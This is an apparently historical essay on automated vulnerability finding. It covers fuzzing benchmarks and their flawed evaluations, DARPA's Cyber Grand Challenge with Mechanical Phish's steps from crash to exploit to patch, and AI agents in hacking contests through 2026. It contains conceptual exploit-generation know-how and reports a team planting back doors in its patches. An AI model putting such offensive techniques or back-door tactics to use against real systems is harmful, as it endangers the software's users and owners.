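The exponential cost of fuzzing depends on choosing inputs at random with a fixed chance of success, and a language model can raise that chance by reading the code and writing a better harness. If one random input in a trillion triggers a flaw, a machine testing 1,000 inputs a second needs almost 32 years on average to find it. If the new harness raises the chance to one in a million, the same machine needs about 17 minutes. When no existing harness reaches the flawed code, the chance is zero until a new one does.

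Evidence from harnesses supports this. The Hacker News reported that AI-written harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines to OSS-Fuzz's coverage of 272 C and C++ projects. FuzzingBrain's project produced 472 new harnesses for 58 libraries connected with the Chromium browser and reported 30 vulnerabilities to the libraries' developers in two weeks. Google had fuzzed parts of that software for years, so those fuzzers had reached the limits of their methods before finding all the flaws.

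Language models probably also have diminishing returns, since they will find the easiest flaws first. Böhme and Falk's measurements can't show how steep the decline is, because a model that reasons about code does not sample inputs at random from a fixed distribution.

Language models also cost more to run than fuzzers. Google's *From finding to fixing* argues that continuously scanning large codebases with the most capable models is too expensive, and that such scanners often report flaws that aren't real. When a fuzzer finds a crash, it also provides the input that caused it, which serves as proof of the vulnerability. So it still makes good economic sense to have a model write the harness and a cheap fuzzer run the repetitive tests.

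### Scoring fuzzers on planted bugs

Real flaws make a poor test of a new fuzzer because nobody knows how many a program contains. In 2016 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues addressed this with LAVA, a tool that plants synthetic vulnerabilities automatically. It looks for input bytes that a program reads but hardly uses, then adds code that misuses memory if those bytes have one particular value.

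The best-known set of such programs, LAVA-M, consists of four small utilities with more than 2,000 planted bugs. Each bug has its own number, which the program prints when an input triggers the bug, so a fuzzer's score is the count of different numbers printed. *V-Fuzz* (2019) is typical of papers that use the benchmark. It reported finding more bugs than a rival fuzzer on three of the programs, including some bugs that LAVA's makers had not managed to trigger.

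The score is a weak measure because of how LAVA plants its bugs. Most are triggered only by a specific four-byte value, a kind of check that defeats AFL's step-by-step search. A fuzzer that can solve such comparisons will score much higher on LAVA-M even if it is no better at anything else. One utility, `who`, also contains more than nine-tenths of the bugs, so the total score mostly reflects performance on that program.

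Rode0day, a recurring contest that began in 2018, tried to prevent teams from tuning their tools to a familiar test by releasing new programs with planted bugs in each round. Teams earned points by submitting inputs that triggered the bugs. They could not reuse answers from earlier rounds, but the bugs were still artificial.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues checked how much that mattered in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021). They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs from Rode0day and LAVA-M, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many planted bugs, and no fuzzer was best on every program. They found none of the roughly 50 real, publicly known flaws in the same programs. The planted bugs tended to lie closer than the real ones to code that fuzzers reach easily.

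Every fuzzer in that experiment scored zero on the real bugs, so a high rank on planted bugs did not predict success on real ones. Planted flaws may still be useful in other tests, since people can plant more realistic ones by hand, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge later did.

### What was wrong with the published evaluations

Fuzzing papers had deeper problems than their choice of bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers and found flaws in every evaluation. Many researchers ran each fuzzer too few times or did not account for chance. Fuzzing is random, so if a new fuzzer and an equally good older one each run once, the new one will do better about half the time. Some runs were too short, which can favour a fuzzer that starts fast and then stalls. Many researchers also did not report clearly which seed files they had used.

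Counting crashes was another source of error. AFL treats a crash as unique if it involves a jump that no earlier crash had, or lacks one that all earlier crashes shared. One bug can therefore produce many "unique" crashes. When Klees and colleagues applied successive fixes to the program cxxfilt, nine of them removed more than 57,000 crashes that AFL had counted as different. A paper that reported those crashes as bugs would have overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000.

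They recommended running each fuzzer repeatedly for at least 24 hours, comparing the results with statistical tests, and counting real, distinct bugs. Two benchmarks from 2020 made such comparisons easier. *Magma* put previously fixed flaws back into current programs and recorded when a fuzzer reached and triggered each one. FuzzBench, a free service from Google, ran fuzzers many times on real programs and ranked them mainly by how much code they reached. The SBFT fuzzing competition, which started in 2023 at a workshop on software testing, used FuzzBench to rank entries by both coverage and bugs found.

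Coverage is a convenient measure because every run covers some code, even when no fuzzer finds a bug. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* notes, citing Böhme and colleagues, that fuzzers that reach more code tend to find more bugs. But when Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman compared ten fuzzers in 2022, they found no strong agreement between the rankings by coverage and by bugs. Small differences in coverage can also hide large differences in efficiency, since Böhme and Falk's result implies that matching a slightly higher score may take twice as many machines. They therefore recommended measuring how long each fuzzer takes to find the same bugs or reach the same code.

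Fuzzing evaluations remained flawed even after Klees and colleagues published their advice. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) surveyed 150 papers published since then and tried to reproduce the results of eight. It found several deficiencies and could not fully confirm the papers' claims. Many of the fuzzers it examined may still have been improvements, but anyone who forecast progress in those years by adding up the gains announced in papers would have expected far more than the tools delivered. AFL, which began as a set of practical tricks with hardly any theory behind it, remained the standard that new fuzzers tried to beat.

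## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013 to 2016: machines that attack and repair

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA tested cyber reasoning systems, programs meant to find, prove and repair vulnerabilities without human help. They competed at capture the flag, a hacking contest that experts had played for years. In DARPA's version, each team received the same programs, defended its own copies and attacked everyone else's. Fuzzing was only the first part of the work, and every machine used AFL for it, according to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017).

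DARPA (2013) announced the contest on 22 October 2013, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Teams could enter at their own expense or apply for a contract. The prizes were a small part of the budget, which the computing magazine Communications of the ACM put at $55 million.

### From 104 teams to seven

*A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a slide deck by Jack Davidson, lists 104 teams at the start, 28 in the qualifying event and seven in the final. Davidson, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, helped build the runner-up.

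In the qualifying event on 3 June 2015, the machines had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs, and a crash was enough to prove a flaw. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its machine found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but finished ninth and missed the final. Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, crashed only 42 programs and prevented crashes in 49, yet it qualified with a system it had built in two and a half weeks.

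Teams' results depended largely on how fast their repaired programs ran. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the Shellphish team's journal article, reports that one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches performed poorly. Trail of Bits still thought its result proved "without a doubt" that a machine could do the work of a talented software auditor. That claim was too strong, because DARPA had deliberately made all 131 programs insecure, and an auditor usually works on much larger software.

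The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. DECREE had only seven system calls, the requests a program can make of its operating system. They let a program stop, send, receive and wait for data, allocate and free memory, and get random numbers. Programs could not store files. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a symbolic execution tool such as KLEE has to imitate each one that a program uses.

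Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE was the main thing that made the contest possible with the technology of the time. GrammaTech, which built the runner-up with the University of Virginia, mentions another advantage in *The Cyber Grand Challenge*: a machine that escaped from the contest would have been useless against ordinary computers. For the same reason, a good result on DECREE was weak evidence of what the machines could do on ordinary software.

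### Rounds and points

The final ran for 96 rounds of at least five minutes each, a little over nine hours in all. DARPA gave each team 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores and allowed no human intervention. The machines received 82 programs, usually with 15 in play at once.

A machine attacked by sending the organisers a proof of vulnerability, which they ran against its six rivals. One kind of proof crashed the target while controlling which instruction it would run next and one other value in the processor. The other kind read four bytes from a secret area of memory.

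In each round, a machine's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 for a broken program to 1 for one that worked properly and was not noticeably slower or larger. Security was 2 if no rival's attack succeeded and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of rivals the machine successfully attacked. An unpatched program earned 200 points if no rival could exploit it and 100 if one could. A machine that protected its own copy and successfully attacked all six rivals earned 400.

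Submitting a patch took the program out of service for one round, in which it scored nothing. If nobody was attacking the program, the team lost at least 200 points. It could regain them only if the patch stopped attacks in two later rounds, and a patch that slowed the program kept losing points. Rivals could also download each patched program and look for a way around the patch. Real organisations face a similar choice about whether to patch, since an update can interrupt or break a working system.

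### One flaw from crash to patch

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain their machine, Mechanical Phish, with a short function that asks for a user's name and prints a greeting. It reserves 20 bytes for the name but doesn't check the length. The machine would handle the flaw like this:

1. **Finding it.** AFL alters its inputs until one contains a name that is too long, and the program crashes. If a password or similar check stands in the way, AFL gets help from the symbolic half of Driller, the team's combined tool.
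2. **Understanding the crash.** The machine follows the crashing input again with a symbol in place of each byte. The first 20 bytes fill the space for the name. The next four overwrite the function's return address.
3. **Building the exploit.** The machine adds two conditions. The first 20 bytes must be a short series of attack instructions, and the next four must be the address at which those instructions will sit. A solver then produces an input that meets both.
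4. **Patching.** A tool called Patcherex rewrites the program so that it encrypts its return addresses. An attacker can still overwrite the address, but the program will decrypt the replacement into something useless.
5. **Deciding whether to deploy.** In the program's second round, the machine checks whether it has an exploit. If it does, it waits one round so that the exploit can run before the patch takes the program out of service. Otherwise it patches at once. If the patched program then performs too badly, the machine restores the original and never patches it again.

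Step 3 resembles AEG's 2011 method. Like AEG, it did not have to bypass data execution prevention, because DECREE left that defence out. Mechanical Phish also had techniques to use against rivals that added such a defence to their patched programs.

Step 4 did not depend on steps 1 to 3. Patcherex hardened programs in general ways, without information about a specific flaw, so it could protect programs in which Mechanical Phish had found no flaws. But the faulty code could remain in the program, and a name that was too long might still crash it.

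Some flaws, such as Heartbleed, leak data without causing a crash. To find them, a component called Colorguard traced inputs that the fuzzer had marked as interesting and checked whether any secret bytes reached the output.

The patches also contained code that no software user would want. Shellphish added a back door to its patched programs so it could easily break into any rival that copied them. It also added an instruction that froze a common analysis tool and, during the final, the organisers' display.

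### Other ways to play

Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 percent by symbolic execution. Brumley warns that these figures reflect only the method used in the last step of finding each bug. Symbolic execution often reached a promising part of a program first, and the fuzzer then found the bug there.

Mayhem used general hardening as well as patches for particular bugs. It generated its own tests for each program and ran them on every candidate patch to check whether it broke or slowed the program. If a patch added more than about 5 percent overhead, Mayhem might leave the flawed original in place unless an attack seemed likely. It patched only ten programs in the whole final.

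Xandra, built by GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, devoted 80 percent of its computing power to attack, 10 percent to defence and 10 percent to management. Its makers worked especially hard to use the network traffic that DARPA supplied, which included thousands of ordinary exchanges with each program. These made good seeds for fuzzing, but many were repetitive, so a modified copy of AFL discarded those that reached no new code. Some exchanges contained a random login code that changed each time the program ran. Xandra looked for these codes and tried replacing them with values from the program's latest output.

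Despite this division of computing power, Xandra was better at defence than attack. Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues report in *Xandra* that the system ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation. By Davidson's count, a rival got past its defences on only one program in one round.

### The result of 4 August 2016

Thousands of spectators watched the final in Las Vegas. DARPA confirmed the first two places the next morning and the third on 7 August, after further checks (DARPA, 2016).

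| Machine (team) | Points | Flags captured | Programs it exploited | Own programs that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
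| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and had the fewest of its own exploited, but it came third. Mayhem won, even though delays in receiving data kept it from capturing any flags after round 49 and from doing anything for roughly the last 30 rounds.

*The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016), a blogger's analysis of DARPA's raw data, gives every machine's score for every round. The totals show that the failure did Mayhem little harm. Mayhem led Xandra by 9,544 points at the end of round 49. Over the remaining 46 rounds, Mayhem scored 125,028 points, and only Xandra scored more, reducing the lead by about 1,500. A machine that never attacked or patched would have scored 125,300 in those rounds.

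An inactive machine would have scored 258,500 points over the whole final and taken third place, because successful attacks were rare. The totals imply that someone had a working attack in only 259 of 1,422 cases, counting each program once per round. In the other 82 percent, a program left unchanged earned its full 200 points.

This estimate assumes that any attack that worked on another machine would also have worked on the idle one. It could be too high, because an attack that failed against six patched rivals might still have worked on an unpatched program. Team Shellphish separately estimated the score by counting the first successful attack on a program against the idle machine in every later round. That gave 255,678 points, still enough for third place.

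Shellphish expected attacks on about 70 percent of the programs, so it chose to patch nearly all of them. It later calculated that it would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched only after launching its own exploits. Davidson made a similar calculation for every team, comparing the points lost by patching programs nobody exploited with the points saved by patching the others. Only Mayhem and Xandra gained from their defenses. Mechanical Phish lost about 12,100 points overall, and Crspy about 24,700.

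The lower placings also depended partly on luck. Identical, unpatched programs should have received identical availability scores in their first round, but teams' averages differed by up to 1.6 percentage points. Shellphish had the lowest average and calculated that exchanging scores with the luckiest team would have closed the gap to second place, though it would not have displaced Mayhem.

### What the machines proved and repaired

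*Re* (Auto, 2017) quotes totals for the final that Chris Eagle posted on a security mailing list in April 2017. The machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 programs, or 24 percent. In at least five of the 20, they found a flaw that the organisers had not planted, so the number of programs with a proved planted flaw is at most 20 and may be 15 or fewer. Nine years after the final, the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge identified 86 percent of the flaws planted in that contest, according to DARPA.

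Most of the proved flaws were stack overflows, the simple kind that AEG and Mayhem had exploited years earlier. Eagle thought only one attack had legitimately exploited heap corruption. Each program managed its heap in a way that was new to the machines, which made such attacks harder.

Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. Programming mistakes caused part of the shortfall, including a stray line of code that stopped the machine from building exploits for programs with several parts. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also blamed the method. Like the other early systems that Heelan criticised, Mechanical Phish could not arrange a program's memory before triggering a flaw.

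We can't work out from the scores how many planted flaws the machines repaired. Teams lost points in the qualifying event for leaving a known flaw in place, but in the final they lost points only if a rival exploited one. The machines wrote 421 replacement programs, but that isn't a count of repaired flaws, because several teams might have patched the same program and some replacements may not have fixed the flaw. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs, then withdrew ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow.

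The best individual results were more impressive than the totals. DARPA had included remakes of famous flaws, and Davidson reports that machines took under five minutes to identify and patch versions of Heartbleed, the flaw behind the Slammer worm, and a notoriously difficult flaw in the mail program Sendmail. This was a better test than the after-the-fact demonstrations that Zalewski had complained about, because no one could adjust the machines after seeing the programs. But the remakes on DECREE were much smaller than the software that contained the original flaws.

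### Goals and forecasts

DARPA's programme page lists three "anticipated future benefits": expert-level analysis and repair at machine speed, a lasting research community, and a public record of the contest. The contest delivered the record, as fuzyll's analysis shows. On the night of the final, Mike Walker, the DARPA programme manager who had launched the contest, named a narrower goal. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) quotes him as saying that the event had given "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible. His claim was fair if it meant that a machine could find, prove and patch a flaw in a small program by itself, but the scores did not show that doing so was usually worthwhile.

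Some of Walker's statements about the future were much bolder than others. In the October 2013 announcement, he noted that repairs took days and said that the term for a new attack "may change from zero-day to zero-second". This is too vague to score as a forecast, because he said "may" and gave no date. The contest couldn't test it either, because a patch took effect two rounds after the round in which a machine submitted it, which was at least five minutes later.

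Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) quotes an organiser marvelling at the fastest reported case, in which a machine analysed and patched an unfamiliar program within five minutes. Exploits could take much longer. ForAllSecure's *Case Study LEGIT_00004* (2016) describes one that took Mayhem an hour and 45 minutes at a contest a few days later.

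At an event in Washington on 9 December 2014, Walker made his boldest claim about capability when he said he believed that "the world series of hacking will soon be won by a machine", as quoted in Nextgov's *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines*. "Soon" suggests a few years. Mayhem, the first machine to try, played human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference the day after the 2016 final and finished last of 15.

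Walker was more careful in the abstract of *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk for security researchers in August 2015. He wrote that the first generation of these systems "will not be able to meaningfully compete against expert analysts or defend production ...". He was right about their capability. Mayhem's last place supports the claim about expert analysts, and Mechanical Phish could handle ordinary Linux programs only if they used very few system calls. But the forecast was easy, because DARPA had designed the contest around an operating system that nobody used. It also doesn't contradict his 2014 statement, since a later generation might win soon.

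In July 2016, he said that nobody yet knew whether autonomy in cyber defence "makes conceptual sense", as quoted in DARPA's *Top Teams’ Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016). As a sponsor promoting the contest, he had little reason to exaggerate his doubts, so they are better evidence of what he believed than his slogans are.

That same month, when asked whether criminals might misuse the technology, he predicted in MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker* that misuse would not be feasible if everyone had access to it, because the bugs "will already have been patched". Brumley hoped for something similar, writing in ForAllSecure's *Why CGC Matters to Me* that if computers could find vulnerabilities automatically, "then the good guys could fix them first".

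Both arguments leave out the delay before users install a fix. Walker's condition also went largely unmet, so his forecast never had a fair test. The magazine reported that teams had to release all their code, but in January 2017 Shellphish believed it was still the only finalist that had published its whole system. DARPA released the patches and attacks that the machines had written during the final, but these are less useful to a defender than the machines themselves.

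After the final, Walker said he was confident that the contest "will speed the day when networked attackers no longer have the inherent advantage". The next morning he said only that automation "may someday overcome the structural advantages of network offense". Both statements are too vague to score because Walker gave no date by which attackers would lose their advantage.

The final offered little evidence for either. Each machine installed its own patches, so the contest also left out that delay. Even so, five of the seven teams lost more points by patching than they saved, mainly because the machines found so few working attacks. The same patches would have been more valuable against stronger attackers.

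### Aeroplanes, cars and chess

Walker compared the final to the Wright brothers' first flight, which did not go far but began a chain of events that made the world smaller. He had made the same comparison before the event to describe what success might mean. It explains why a weak prototype can matter but doesn't show whether this one did, because people remember the Wright brothers for what followed, and many other prototypes led nowhere.

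Self-driving cars were a closer comparison, since DARPA had also used contests to develop them. In *DARPA*, a Department of Defense article on the final, Walker recalls Stanley, the car that won the 2005 race. Stanley could not drive on streets or handle traffic, but Walker said its descendants were driving themselves on American streets by 2016. He said the new machines were at Stanley's stage because they ran only on a very simple system, used enormous computing power on small programs, and needed a great deal of engineering before they could protect real networks.

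The comparison with self-driving cars illustrates the distance between a prototype and a product well. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues likewise compared DECREE to the desert in which the first cars raced. The comparison is weaker once the product is in use, because attackers search for the one situation in which a system will fail, which other drivers rarely do. Attackers can also use the same technology as defenders. Walker himself had said in July that the path to full autonomy was clear for cars but not for cyber defence.

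For chess, Walker pointed to the first tournament for machines only, which the Association for Computing Machinery held in 1970. He wanted to give hacking machines a similar "league of their own" until later machines could compete with the best people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 27 years later, in 1997. The same interval after the 2016 final would end in 2043, which is hard to reconcile with "soon". Stanley's successors took about 11 years to reach the streets, which would point to 2027. The two analogies are little help in setting a date because they differ by 16 years.

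Chess has fixed rules and a complete list of legal moves. Capture the flag also has fixed rules, so the comparison with chess suits the contest better than it suits the defence of real networks, where people invent new kinds of attack. Brumley, whose machine won, wrote that it would look only for the kinds of vulnerability people had programmed it to look for.

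## Machines against human hackers and in real use, 2016 to 2026

In August 2015, eight months after Walker said a machine would soon win the top human hacking contest, a reporter asked hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas about his prediction. Everyone who spoke to the reporter expected people to keep winning for years (Defense One, *Hackers to Military*, 2015).

They differed on how many years it would take. One man who had worked in a university's security operations centre guessed seven to ten, because computers have an advantage in a timed contest to collect flags. Michael Bilzor, an instructor at the US Naval Academy, said it would take "at least a decade" to build a machine that could find and exploit any kind of flaw on any system. A hacker providing technical support for the contest thought some tasks would always be beyond machines. His example was logic errors, in which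 a program runs as written but doesn't do what its owner wanted. Machines have trouble telling these errors from deliberate features.

### Mayhem at DEF CON, August 2016

To accommodate Mayhem, the organisers ran the 2016 contest on DECREE, the simplified operating system from DARPA's final, so the human teams had to learn the machine's platform. Mayhem still came last of 15. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast that ForAllSecure produced about its own system, Vamosi says Mayhem scored about 73,000 points and the winners 133,000. The team in 14th place was only 300 points ahead of Mayhem.

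Mayhem's total at DEF CON may overstate how well it performed. A machine that did nothing would have come third in DARPA's final, and if DEF CON's scoring was similar, Mayhem earned many of its points simply because nobody broke into its programs.

Mayhem also had technical handicaps. DARPA's organisers kept their contest infrastructure secret because they worried about leaks, so the DEF CON organisers wrote a compatible version and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The new version swapped the sender and receiver in the records of network traffic, which are a valuable source of other teams' exploits. Human players noticed and allowed for the swap, but Mayhem couldn't interpret the records. Alex Rebert, a co-founder of ForAllSecure, spent much of a night correcting the problem, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes. The rules allowed this help, but it meant that Mayhem's result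 wasn't strictly that of an unaided machine.

DEF CON's tasks were also harder than those in DARPA's final. Tyler, captain of the winning Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) from Carnegie Mellon University, had worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge for two years. He recalled that the programs in DARPA's final were mostly easy to medium in difficulty, while DEF CON had a dozen or fewer, all very hard. His teammate Ned said he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done without the faults.

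During the main part of the contest, Mayhem was sometimes ahead of one or two human teams. It also surprised the winning team, PPP. George Hotz, a well-known hacker playing for PPP, was still working out how to exploit an awkward bug when Mayhem used it against his team. Tyler describes an exploit of this kind, for a bug that PPP's players had thought could only crash the program. It began with a single zero byte written in the wrong place, which changed a stored address. The program then loaded the wrong values into its variables, and those values made a second attack possible.

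Patches were public, as in DARPA's final, and human teams copied some of Mayhem's. PPP knew how Mayhem worked and trusted its patches not to contain a back door like Shellphish's. So Mayhem could do useful work at this level, though most of these stories come from its makers, who had a product to sell.

Another team combined its people with the machine it had built for DARPA's contest and finished tenth. Rebert pointed out that nobody can tell whether the people or the machine deserve the credit for such results.

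### Why little changed for so long

PPP went on to finish first or second in every DEF CON final up to 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's hacking team wins fourth straight, record ninth overall DEF CON*. Ned thought teams could have automated far more of the contest after 2016, but he saw little reason for them to do so. Most players are hobbyists or students, and building a machine like Mayhem takes years of paid work.

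Language models removed much of that cost. A general model can already read a task description, write a script and operate the usual hacking tools, so a small team can build a contest machine from models and tools that others have paid to develop.

### Quick successes and long stalls, 2025

Anthropic (2025) entered its model Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th of about 180. At PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, both in April, it solved nothing. About 70 percent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, but the teams that reach a DEF CON final come from the 30 percent that solved at least one task.

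Claude sometimes had human help. In PicoCTF, a contest for secondary school pupils, an Anthropic researcher spent part of the time typing task details into a chat window. Progress was slowest during that part, and much faster when Claude had direct access to a computer with standard security tools.

In the two defence contests, Claude protected a network while attackers tried to break into it. It came 10th of 28 in the first, although the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. It came sixth of nine in the second, where it did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras. One server in the second contest showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The pictures filled Claude's working memory, so the software summarised them for a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record that it had been trying to log in. Like the swapped traffic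 records in 2016, this would have delayed a person by a few seconds.

Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, and the training company Hack The Box ran a contest in March 2025 to compare machines with people. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, reports that four of the seven agents that Palisade evaluated solved 19 of the 20 tasks. The best agent, CAI, came 20th among 403 registered teams, 158 of which solved at least one task. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* is right about most of the human teams but not about the best ones.

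The tasks also suited machines. They covered only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and CTFtime's *AI vs Human CTF Challenge* lists their difficulty as very easy to medium. In Cyber Apocalypse, a broader Hack The Box event the same year, CAI solved 20 of 62 tasks and came 859th. The other agents each solved between two and five.

| Contest | Date | Machine entrant | Result |
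|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON final | August 2016 | Mayhem, with some human repairs | 15th of 15 |
| PicoCTF | March 2025 | Claude, partly operated by a person | 297th of 10,460 |
| Palisade and Hack The Box | March 2025 | CAI, the best of the agents | 20th of 403 |
| PlaidCTF | April 2025 | Claude | Nothing solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | April 2025 | Claude | Nothing solved |
| Airbnb | June 2025 | Claude | 39th of about 180 |
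| Cyber Apocalypse | 2025 | CAI, the best of the agents | 859th; 8,129 human teams registered |
| BSidesSF | 2026 | Veria Labs' agents | 1st of 688, level on points with 15 others |
| Collegiate defence contest | 2026 | Up to 32 Anthropic agents, with little human help | 7th of 11 |
| Codegate final | July 2026 | An "AI hacker" | 18th in the general division |

### The first wins, 2026

The security company Veria Labs built an automated system that took first place at BSidesSF 2026, a contest attached to a San Francisco security conference. The system set several language models to work on each task at once, each in its own isolated environment. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes how the models divided the work. A small, quick model handled the easiest tasks, while a slower one reasoned more deeply about the hard ones. Another model coordinated the agents and, when one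 seemed stuck, passed on what the others had found.

The system and 15 other teams solved all 52 tasks, and the organisers ranked them by speed. The win is good evidence that machines had become fast at tasks of this difficulty, but it can't show that they could solve anything the best human teams could not.

Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, argues that the usual contest format, separate puzzles each worth a fixed number of points, no longer works. Debono writes that models now solve most of these puzzles at the first attempt, so the ranking mainly reflects how much a team can spend on AI. His employer, the security company OtterSec, put up $100,000 for contests that could still distinguish good players from bad. Debono had his own new format to promote, but the BSidesSF result supports his complaint.

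Machines did less well in other contests. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI still could not solve most tasks on its own at the hardest contests, including DEF CON. Anthropic's agents came seventh of 11 in a college network defence contest, although they outnumbered each student team by up to four to one, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

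Codegate, a large South Korean hacking contest, admitted an AI entrant to its final for the first time in July. The AI competed alone and came 18th in the general division, behind human teams with good AI tools. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that which AI models teams chose and how they combined them still strongly influenced the result.

### People who use AI

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that AI agents also had accounts on 17 of the 25 highest-placed teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest. This doesn't prove that the agents caused the high placements, since strong teams were the most likely to use them. The designated agent accounts submitted only 4.2 percent of the correct answers, though players could also have used AI from their personal accounts.

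An earlier Hack The Box event, NeuroGrid in November 2025, gave the same 36 tasks to teams with and without AI. Teams with AI solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but among the top 5 percent the ratio fell to about 1.7. One human team solved all 36 tasks, while the best AI team solved 32.

*DEF CON Quals 2026* (CloudLabs UFSCar, 2026) describes how people and agents divided the work on a joint Brazilian team of about 73 people, which came 28th of 686 in the DEF CON qualifier of May 2026. One task consisted of photographs of paper strips with fragments of network traffic on them, but the fragment with the administrator's login code was missing. People typed in the rest, and one of them realised that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole message, limited what the missing code could be. To use the checksum, they needed the exact second at which the server had sent the message.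 After two people had guessed wrong, a third asked an agent to work it out from the timing of neighbouring messages, and the agent's answer led to the solution.

On another task, decoding a radio recording, an agent made things worse by finding a pattern of 32 evenly spaced tones that fitted the data well but was wrong. The team believed in the pattern for some time. Agents then tried many other decodings, also without success.

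### The DEF CON final of August 2026

Georgia Tech reported that Team Blue Water won the 2026 final with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797 and SuperDiceCodeLovers with 425,686. Nine of the winners were students or researchers at the university. The tasks included defending the 1994 Netscape Navigator browser, programming in an invented language of bird emoji, and a battle between bots. Teams could work overnight between sessions.

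It is unclear how much the finalists relied on AI. Georgia Tech doesn't discuss AI and credits people, such as the doctoral student who built a service to recover stolen flags from recorded traffic. But the qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work, and teams this skilled very likely used it in the final.

No machine had won the top contest by then, so Walker's "soon" was wrong. The hackers who told Defense One it would take years were right. Bilzor's "at least a decade" has also held, because the decade ended in August 2025 without a machine that could do everything he described. His forecast was cautious because it set only a minimum.

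The guess of seven to ten years pointed to 2022 to 2025, but it is harder to judge because the man didn't specify the contest. He was wrong about DEF CON. For ordinary contests, he was right if beating most human teams in March 2025 is enough, and off by less than a year if the machine had to win. Strictly speaking, his forecast is too vague to score. His reasoning about speed held up well, though, because speed decided the BSidesSF contest.

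The next final, in 2027, may not settle the matter either, because a machine able to win might not be allowed to enter. A rule that people must lead the work seems to exclude a machine playing alone, and autonomous agents already had a separate contest at DEF CON in 2026, AI Village's *HalCTF*. LakeCTF in Switzerland went further and banned AI altogether in 2026, according to EPFL, the university that hosts it. Meanwhile, the models have improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model beat the British government's hardest simulated network.

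### What the contests left out

A good contest result is still weak evidence of how well a system would handle ordinary software. According to Defense One, even a team at a normal DEF CON contest might use 200 system calls, while DECREE had seven. DARPA's contest also concentrated on memory corruption, which often causes a crash. If an online shop wrongly accepts the same discount code twice, the program doesn't crash or corrupt memory. A fuzzer reports nothing, because only someone who knows the shop's rules can see that anything is wrong.

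Ned agreed with Brumley that such tools find only what people have told them to look for. He added that the flaws had changed little in a decade, while the techniques for exploiting them changed every year. Someone therefore has to keep updating an automatic exploit writer, and that work doesn't show up in a one-day contest.

Contest players also know that a flaw exists, what form the answer takes and when they have found it. Shapira notes that on real software an agent has to work out which odd behaviour matters and avoid damaging the system while it looks.

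### CHESS and the return of people

DARPA's next programme, CHESS (Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security), was announced in 2018 and addressed the first of these gaps. In the announcement, quoted by OODA Loop, DARPA said that some classes of vulnerability "require human insight and/or contextually sensitive reasoning". A machine would do most of the analysis, identify what it could not determine from the code, and present that as a question a person could answer. In the shop example, the question might be whether a customer should be able to use a code twice. The machine would then use the answer to produce a proof of vulnerability and a patch.

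DARPA wanted people of varying skill to be able to answer, possibly even some with no technical training. That would ease the shortage of experts, which was one reason for automating the work. DARPA also wanted test programs that resembled large, real software, unlike the small ones written for DECREE.

These were research goals, and DARPA said reaching them would take breakthroughs. OODA Loop's writer, whom the 2016 final had surprised, went further, expecting "another revolution in the cyber domain" during the programme's 42 months. That forecast is too vague to score, though the programme ended years before machines began winning contests.

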